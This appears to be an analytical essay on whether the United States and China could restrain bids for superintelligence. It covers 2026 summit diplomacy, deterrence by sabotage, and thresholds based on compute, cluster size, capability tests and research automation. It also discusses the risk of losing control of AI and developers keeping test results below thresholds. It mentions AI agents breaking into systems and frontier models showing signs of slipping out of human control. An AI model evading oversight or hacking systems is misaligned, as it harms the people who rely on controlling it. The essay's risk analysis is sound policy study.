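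Beijing had some reason to distrust the American proposal. Amodei had also written in the Financial Times that democracies should slow down but keep their lead over authoritarian states, partly by not selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Sarah Sun, who founded an AI safety community in Shanghai, said that remarks like this made the warnings look like an excuse to contain China. Both points come from a New York Times report relayed by the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 in *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量*. The nationalist tabloid Global Times said the proposal had a "hidden agenda", according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026).

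Beijing rejected a plan in which one rival would slow down while keeping the other further behind, which is not mutual forbearance. Beijing showed that it would not accept a slowdown on those terms, but how it would respond to an even-handed offer is still unknown.

### The United States is ahead and not slowing down

The United States has more to hold back, since American companies lead. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race. In November, at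 the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology, but added that "we have to watch it", according to the American broadcaster VOA.

Finnemore and Sikkink's test for a norm was whether governments feel they must justify breaking it. Trump presents the American lead as an achievement, and he seems to think that slowing down, rather than racing, would need an excuse.

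It is harder to say whether the United States is already making a bid. The government lets companies pursue superintelligence and wants them to stay ahead of China's, which is different from planning to use the result to impose its will on rivals. But China can't be sure of American intentions and has to judge by conduct. That includes export controls, which slow China down and leave American companies free to continue. Washington has made exceptions, such as licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and Trump has suggested selling China the company's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Those concessions are designed to let the United States keep its lead.

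Some American politicians want restraint. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence in the strict sense of the term. Her call suggests that the government had no such policy at the time.

### Has either side threatened sabotage?

The official language about AI at the two summits in the autumn of 2026 contained no threats. In September the White House wrote of exchanging views and warning each other about incidents, and in Shenzhen Xi called for communication and coordination. The open threats were about trade, with China's Commerce Ministry warning of countermeasures against the new chip restrictions, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If fear of sabotage were already holding the two countries back, as MAIM's proponents have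 sometimes claimed, one might expect threats about AI too. MIRI asked in a 2025 analysis why nobody had observed any.

One government could have threatened the other in private, which would be enough for deterrence because only the target needs to hear the threat. But such a threat, if believed, would give the target a reason to slow its companies down, and Trump was promising to do the opposite. So either nobody has made the threat or it has not yet worked. MAIM's proponents can reply that it only predicts what will happen at a later stage, but in that case there is not yet any restraint under MAIM for the two governments to write down.

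### Why the companies' pauses are weak evidence

The closest thing to restraint in 2026 came from American companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated the models involved, paused part of its training and strengthened its monitoring, according to *AI会否失控毁灭人类*, a column in the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Zaobao. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months.

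Those were company decisions, and they are weak evidence of what the American government would do. OpenAI paused to repair its defences. Zaobao contrasts this with 1974, when biologists called for a halt to some genetic experiments before anything had gone wrong, so that they could assess the risks. A company that pauses for repairs will resume when they are finished, whatever Chinese laboratories do in the meantime. Beijing can't reciprocate such a pause, because nobody has offered to prolong it in return. A pause at one company also doesn't stop its competitors, and the President had ruled out making them stop.

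The pauses count against the view that competition makes any slowdown impossible, since leading developers interrupted valuable work for weeks and stayed in business. A pause would be evidence of restraint by the US government if the government ordered it, or announced that it would maintain it for as long as China paused too.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. In an essay of 22 November, quoted at length by TheWrap, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. His remedy in the quoted passages is for the whole industry to leave its "default path", and it does not involve rival states or their threats.

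In a separate post, Wang pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. Wang, Zuckerberg and Amodei are probably norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Zuckerberg's standard is loose, because a company could devote a tenth of a very large number of chips to recursive self-improvement and still comply. It also suits a business that earns its money from customers. But it treats heavy investment in recursive self-improvement as something a company ought to avoid, which neither government has done.

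### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at their last meeting before Joe Biden left office, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because, as far as anyone knew, neither country planned to let an AI launch its missiles. The agreement put an existing practice into words and did not limit how capable an AI either country could build.

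The next step came when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The main American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a bilateral channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which reproduces the passage on AI. The administration uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI in general.

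The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement was similar in substance, and also mentioned a way of communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But two days later Guo was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

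The two governments agreed to talk, but they had a larger disagreement about where the talks should lead. Guo wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

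They also left "incident" undefined. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.

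The channel could be valuable in a crisis, for example by helping one government convince the other that an attack was an accident. But it is designed for things that go wrong, so a country that built superintelligence as planned would have no incident to report.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said cooperation was difficult because the United States was ahead but China was near enough to believe it could catch up. His estimate has proved fairly accurate, though the two governments went slightly further in November.

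### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, previewed the next summit in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Treasury released the text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences. The reported remarks contain no commitment to slow AI development.

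If the two governments shared testing methods, they might agree on which model abilities are dangerous. In September, Bessent also suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither side has to give up an advantage over the other on those subjects, because both would be safer if terrorists had no such weapons.

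Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs records. In September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in case they weakened the American lead. He may have changed his mind less than it appears, since on the same trip he also spoke against rules that might stifle AI. A guardrail could be a rule about how people use AI, which would not slow development.

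Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. It covers far more than the 2024 promise, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form because one side described it on television. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that a ministry approved the software a year earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

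The White House had promised another exchange in the dialogue by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the two presidents kept to the schedule. But an hour-long meeting where leaders also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran is not a technical session where officials could define what counts as an incident.

The table places each development on the steps from tacit restraint to treaty.

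| Development | Step reached | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Joint statement, made in two separate accounts | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Joint statement; could become a non-binding agreement once officials settle the details | Nothing |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Unilateral declaration, of aims for the talks | Nothing |
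| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Short of a joint statement; Trump's spoken account | Not specified |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Short of a joint statement; Bessent's spoken account | Military decisions by AI alone, without a definition |
| No bid for superintelligence | None; no clear tacit restraint either | Nothing |

The only two substantive restraints so far both concern how armed forces use AI. Governments find such promises easier to make because they can keep all their AI and continue improving it. A promise not to make a bid for superintelligence would require at least one of the two countries to refrain from building something.

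### The *Qiushi* article

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article by Qing Yuan on global AI governance. The journal's website, 求是网, published an extract on 27 November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?"). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

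Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of intelligence, so Qing may have meant rapid progress rather than AI systems improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

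The rest of the extract supports a modest reading. The sentence comes last in a list of cross-border dangers, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then gives about as much space to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing a World Bank estimate that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models. The extract does not call for anyone to slow down.

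China's internet regulator had described something like this danger in 2025, but a warning about human survival seems to be new in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal. In June, *Qiushi* had published an article with nearly the opposite message, that AI is a tool with no will of its own and that people panic about machines replacing humans because they don't understand AI. Two articles by different authors don't establish a trend, but *Qiushi*'s editors evidently did not regret publishing Yang's November essay, because they publicised the passage again after the summit.

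The article may mainly affect what Chinese officials feel able to discuss. Officials who raise the risk of losing control of AI in talks with Americans can now cite the Party's own journal, so they are less likely to sound as if they are repeating Amodei. Qing also argues that no country can manage these risks alone, which is a reason to negotiate.

Xi's phrase "under human control" and Bessent's "human judgment firmly in command" are close enough that diplomats could probably combine them into a joint sentence. That sentence would commit the two governments to very little on superintelligence, since a government trying to build it would expect, or at least claim, to control it.

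## Where could the line be drawn?

A rule needs to set the threshold at which permitted AI development becomes a forbidden bid for superintelligence, because a government cannot tell from the phrase "under human control" which projects it would have to give up.

Schelling's focal points, such as a river between two armies or a rule of "no gas", help explain which thresholds rivals could find and keep. Partial limits are harder to hold. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an online summary of his book, explains that when an army fighting over a city retreats 13 kilometres, its enemy may expect it to retreat further. Schelling also listed several partial rules for gas, such as using it only against soldiers or only after a warning, but none stands out from the others.

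The line against using nuclear weapons is as simple as "no gas". In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) marvelled that nobody had used one in war since 1945. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had complained that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false. The smallest nuclear warheads are indeed no more powerful than a large load of ordinary bombs. The line held anyway, because everyone could tell which side of it a weapon was on.

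A line doesn't have to fall exactly where the danger begins, as long as both sides can recognise it and won't confuse it with another. AI development has a few such points, but most would be inconvenient limits. A ban on new models would be clear, but it would require both countries to give up a great deal. A ban on training runs larger than the largest so far would be more modest and would set the limit at the status quo. But it might preserve the American lead, which Beijing has refused to accept, and a larger run does not always produce a more dangerous model. Most proposals therefore rely on one of the measures below.

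| Threshold | What is measured | Who measures it | How to evade it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model, in FLOP | The developer; outsiders can estimate it | Leave some of the work out of the count, or learn from a larger model | Quickly, as algorithms improve |
| Cluster size | AI chips linked together | Owners and governments | Spread training over several smaller clusters, or hide chips | Quickly, for the same reason |
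| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Developers or outside evaluators | Test half-heartedly, or improve the model afterwards | Single tests last months or a few years |
| Automation of AI research | How much research AI does without people | So far, mainly the companies themselves | Keep people nominally in charge | The definition lasts, but may give little warning |

### A cap on training compute

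Compute is a strong candidate for the main measure. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most robust tracker of AI capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that developers share. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best attainable performance rises steadily with compute, even after developers refine their models with further training. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training.

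Negotiators would still have to choose a number. Powers of ten stand out a little, but 10²⁵ FLOP is no more obvious a choice than 10²⁶. The largest runs have probably already passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Any fixed compute limit would permit more capable models each year, because better algorithms and data let developers do more with the same compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of slightly less than 3 each year.

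Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about 6 times a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, into a single capability number C for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives e^1.77, or about 6. Much of the uncertainty is in k, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Across those families, the results ranged from no gain at all to 50 times a year.

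MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. This kind of progress matters most for a cap. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post found 16 to 26 plausible for the falling cost of a benchmark score, but thought it overstated progress in algorithms.

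Suppose two states agree to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and leave it unchanged for three years. The table shows what the cap would allow at the end of that period, and how far they would have needed to lower it to keep capability constant.

| Efficiency gain per year | After three years, a 10²⁵ FLOP run does what once took | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
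| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The states could agree to lower the cap automatically, but they would have to agree on the rate. If they assumed a rate of 3 times a year and the true rate was 6, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, collects estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author guesses 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says his answer might vary from day to day.

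These figures may exaggerate how quickly a cap would fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, and that much of that progress has favoured large training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

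If that pattern continues, a cap would slow some of the progress that would otherwise undermine it. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers under a long-term limit might get steadily better at using small runs. A cap would probably hold up better at first than the table implies, but negotiators couldn't count on that for long.

An equal cap would also affect companies unequally. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The country with the more efficient developers could build better models under the same cap, so its rival might refuse to sign.

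### What counts as training?

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A cap on training compute set between the two amounts would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

OpenAI managed this by concentrating on post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining on a mass of text. In Epoch AI's illustration, new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance, while still spending $2 million on post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern.

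GPT-5 was an unusual case for OpenAI, but other companies' training compute also grew slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. A cap at that level would not have stopped most of the progress of those years. Epoch AI thought the slow growth was temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also counts only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, if experiments are included. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A cap that excluded experiments would let a company do much of its work outside the limit, but if the cap included them, inspectors would have to decide which of the company's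 thousands of small jobs contributed to which model.

Small models can also learn from large ones through a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. Unless the cap counted the larger model's compute, developers could get around it by distilling any powerful model that already exists. Counting that compute would require someone to trace where each model's training data came from.

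Developers can even improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if this raised capabilities to dangerous levels, governments might have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

### Limiting the size of clusters

Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes a regime that combines a compute cap with a hardware limit. States would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into datacentres they monitor. Counting chips requires fewer judgements than deciding what counts as part of a training run. But a cluster limit prevents dangerous training only if that training needs a large cluster.

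Developers may be able to avoid this by linking several clusters. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says in an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5* that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough compute available. Using many small, scattered clusters would be harder. Barnett suggests responding, if it became practical, by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Lowering the maximum size would mean monitoring more universities and businesses that have no interest in building superintelligence.

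Better algorithms would weaken a cluster limit too, because they reduce the hardware needed to reach each level of capability. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, the limit would be useless. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on AI research itself. Controlling research as well as hardware would demand much more of governments than the original limit.

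The limit also has to work before anyone trains the model. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a few, so it could operate on clusters that the rule doesn't cover.

### Testing what a model can do

Governments worry about compute because of what it lets AI do, so they might prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of critical capabilities includes highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A model that can carry out such an attack is dangerous however little compute went into it, so this kind of limit wouldn't need to change as algorithms improved.

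A line based on test results would be hard to apply. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning the best models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. Results also depend heavily on the wording of the questions, the software tools around the model and how long it may work on an answer. Two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed the line. A developer could also keep its model's results below the line by testing it less thoroughly.

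Developers can't reliably predict these abilities either. MIRI gives the example of finding software vulnerabilities, where companies have been unable to say how well their next model will do. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after testing it, through further training and better tools. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that tries to build the best programming model will probably get one that is better at AI research too.

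A test can show that a model is over the line only after the model has been built. Barnett argues that its developer might then be unable to prove to other states that it had deleted every copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A capability threshold might therefore have to be set well below the level that states fear, with enough room for the next model to be more capable than anyone expected.

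A combined index would stay useful longer than any single test. Ho and colleagues tried using theirs to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise in the data, they could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulations included no acceleration, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation and warn against treating it as definitive by itself.

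### How much of the research does AI do?

Hendrycks and colleagues define intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. This threshold is the closest to what they fear, and it marks a difference in kind. The only obvious places to draw a line are where automation begins and where it becomes complete. AI companies passed the first when they began using AI in their research. The second comes when people no longer take part, which may be too late.

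Everything between the two is a matter of degree, and different measures support different conclusions about the same period. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet the company found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI development. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

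A Chinese official could take Anthropic's 26% as evidence that recursion was close, since the share had grown more than 26-fold in half a year. An American official could reply that the pace of progress had not doubled. OpenAI's announcement wouldn't settle the argument, because it concerns what a system can do, not how much of the company's research it does. A treaty could forbid AI from leading more than half of a company's research, but half of the research at Anthropic and half at a Chinese company might involve quite different amounts of automation.

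Drawing the line at "fully autonomous" would avoid the percentages, but a company could comply by having an employee approve each experiment without really examining it. Inspectors would have to judge whether that employee was making decisions or merely clicking a button.

It is also unclear how much warning this line would give. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while MIRI's critique says it could be days or weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI can accelerate its own development through software alone, limits on hardware won't slow it down, and rules adequate at the start could soon fall short.

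Whether that would happen depends partly on how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. If the return is high enough, each improvement makes the next come faster; otherwise, the acceleration fades. Epoch AI finds that existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and that a shortage of compute might also hold the process back. Given this uncertainty, a government can't safely assume it would have months to respond.

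### Do red lines have to be clear?

MIRI argues that for a threat to work, a state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, its rival must be able to see the crossing, and both must understand where the line is. MIRI thinks the line can be drawn no later than recursion. The distance from AI that writes software by itself to AI that designs a decisive weapon might be very short. A state could also approach the line in small steps, which Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing", and Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% shows how this could happen without anyone intending it.

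Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation by themselves would clearly justify sabotage. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws often depend on words like "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Tax law is more exact, and they consider it unusually fragile, presumably because people can plan around a precise rule.

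Leaving the line vague has some merit. A government that doesn't know exactly what will provoke its rival may be more cautious than a precise line would require. A published cap of 10²⁵ FLOP encourages companies to see what they can do with slightly less compute.

But the power grid is a poor comparison. The amount of damage that would bring a nuclear response is uncertain, but an attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognise, and no company carries out small attacks as part of its normal business. AI companies, however, automate more of their research as their models improve. A state gives up little by not attacking power grids, but it would have to give up useful research to stay well clear of recursion.

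Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", can be too vague. They expect talks or, failing that, early acts of sabotage to make the line clearer. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), an American political blog, criticised Schelling for a similar belief about the bombing of North Vietnam, arguing that governments are not single rational actors and that a bombing campaign affects many people with different interests, strengthening some and weakening others. Likewise, a Chinese cyberattack on an American training run might persuade one adviser to slow down and another to move the project underground.

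Vagueness causes more trouble in an agreement than in a threat. A state that makes a threat also decides when to carry it out, so it can leave the line unclear and judge each case as it arises. In an agreement, both states have to apply the same words to themselves and to each other. If a text forbade "destabilising" AI research, Washington and Beijing might sincerely disagree about whether Anthropic was complying. Courts can work with a word like "reasonable" because a judge decides what it means, but the United States and China have no judge whose ruling both would accept on such a matter. Each government would also have to turn the agreement into rules for its own companies, which can't plan their research around unpredictable objections from a foreign government.

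A vague line weakens assurance too. If a state can't tell whether it is complying, it may protect its datacentres or continue some research in secret, and its rival could take either as proof of a bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining these thresholds a "wicked problem" that needs continual adjustment because no technical solution will settle it. That favours attaching milder consequences to the numbers. Two governments could agree that a training run above a certain size, or a jump in a shared capability index, obliges the country responsible to explain what it is doing. A false alarm would then lead to a meeting instead of an attack. They could revise the numbers every few months as algorithms improved, and reserve the prohibition for fully autonomous AI research.

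## Why would a state that might win hold back?

A clear threshold would define what a state had to give up, but the state would still need a reason to do so. Rivals keep agreements mostly because they expect to keep dealing with each other. A state that breaks a trade deal gains for a while, but then its partner retaliates and both are worse off for years. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the prospect of later punishment sustains cooperation. A bid for superintelligence is different because the first state to succeed might never be punished.

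In an invented example, two states each earn 3 points a year while both hold back. A state that cheats earns 5 in the first year, but then cooperation ends for good and each earns 1 a year. If a point next year is worth 0.9 of a point now, holding back is worth 30 in total and cheating only 14. But if cheating also brings a chance w of winning outright after the first year, and victory is worth 100, cheating is worth 14 + 81w. That exceeds 30 once w is above about 0.2, so an agreement that looked very safe fails once either state thinks cheating gives it more than about a one-in-five chance of winning.

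Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon studied a more elaborate version in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In their model, two rivals repeatedly choose to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. As the rivals come to believe AGI is near, they expect less time for cheating to be punished, so the risk of detection deters them less. An agreement could therefore hold for years and then weaken when it matters most.

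### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that because war is costly, almost any dispute should have a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason states fight anyway, he argues, is that a state about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem is general. If power shifts far and fast enough, bargaining can fail even when each side knows everything about the other.

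Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 in all, of which 10 comes from this year's harvest. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of taking everything and loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning, and the other will be too weak to insist on anything. The rising state can hand over all of this year's harvest, but nothing will make it keep a promise to be generous next year. The declining state can therefore count on only 10 from peace and expects 40 from war, so it attacks.

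Superintelligence could shift power much further than that. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries got the bomb. So although the commitment problem makes preventive war tempting, states don't always start one.

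Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival even if AI made this easy. Its conduct today may be a poor guide to what it would do once no other state could constrain it, and a penalty that looks large now might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Intentions also change, because presidents leave office and power can change the people who hold it. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a leader who broke his word to an adversary and gained by it.

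Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy China. American promises then need only make Beijing confident enough not to attack, and only until it expects to catch up. They also consider ways to make misuse harder, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules an AI must follow. But Beijing would have to trust that nobody in Washington would rewrite those rules.

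A promise not to build superintelligence is easier to believe than a promise not to misuse it. A state that hasn't built it still has to fear retaliation, so its rivals can enforce the promise not to build as long as they can see a breach coming. Once the state has superintelligence, its rivals may have no way to punish it for misuse.

### The leader and the follower

Both rivals face the commitment problem, but they don't want the same agreement.

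| | The leader | The follower |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives up by holding back | The best chance of a decisive advantage | A smaller chance of one |
| What it fears in a race | Sabotage, or losing control of its own AI | Defeat, or the leader losing control |
| What it fears in an agreement | The follower uses the pause to catch up | The leader's advantage becomes permanent |
| What terms it will want | A pause that preserves its lead | Time and chips to close the gap |

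Beijing has already rejected a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, and Washington would probably reject one that let China catch up. Jim Mitre writes in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that an American crash programme might provoke China to race, which would make the world less stable, while a moratorium might let China get ahead.

The size of the American lead also matters, and estimates vary widely. In April, The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* put it at two to three months. In September, Trump put it at a year or more. A country only months ahead can't count on winning, which should make it more willing to stop, but its rival may then think it can win. A larger lead would let the United States pause for a while and stay ahead, but it also makes an American victory look more likely. An agreement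 may be easiest when neither government is confident about who would win.

### What if the winner loses control?

A state could have reason to hold back even if it had no rivals. Suppose it could make its bid for superintelligence unopposed. Let V again be the value of success, q the chance of losing control of the result, and K the loss if that happens. The bid is worth

(1 − q)V − qK,

which is negative when q > V / (V + K). With V = 10 and K = 50, the bid is not worth making once q exceeds about 0.17. These numbers are illustrative, and 50 is an arbitrary figure for a disaster that might include human extinction. With K = 1,000 the limit would be 1%.

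The condition resembles the one for deterrence by sabotage, except that nobody has to detect the bid or carry out a threat. Whether it holds depends on what leaders believe about q. With V = 10 and K = 50, a president who thinks q is 5% will value the bid at 7, while one who thinks it is 30% will value it at −8. Experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control, so either president could find qualified advisers who support his estimate. Tests on weaker models can inform the estimate but can't settle it.

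The calculation changes if a rival might go ahead anyway. Let p be the chance that the rival builds superintelligence if this state doesn't, and suppose that being at the rival's mercy would be as bad as losing control. Holding back is now worth −pK instead of zero, so the state bids whenever

q < (V + pK) / (V + K).

| Chance that the rival goes ahead | Risk of losing control below which a state would still bid |
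|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that a state which bids is sure to reach superintelligence first. Its last row describes a state so certain of its rival's intentions that it would accept almost any risk of catastrophe. If its leaders thought defeat only half as bad as losing control, the highest risk they would accept would fall from 100% to 58%. Assurance about the rival also makes a large difference, since lowering p from 50% to 10% more than halves the risk a state will accept.

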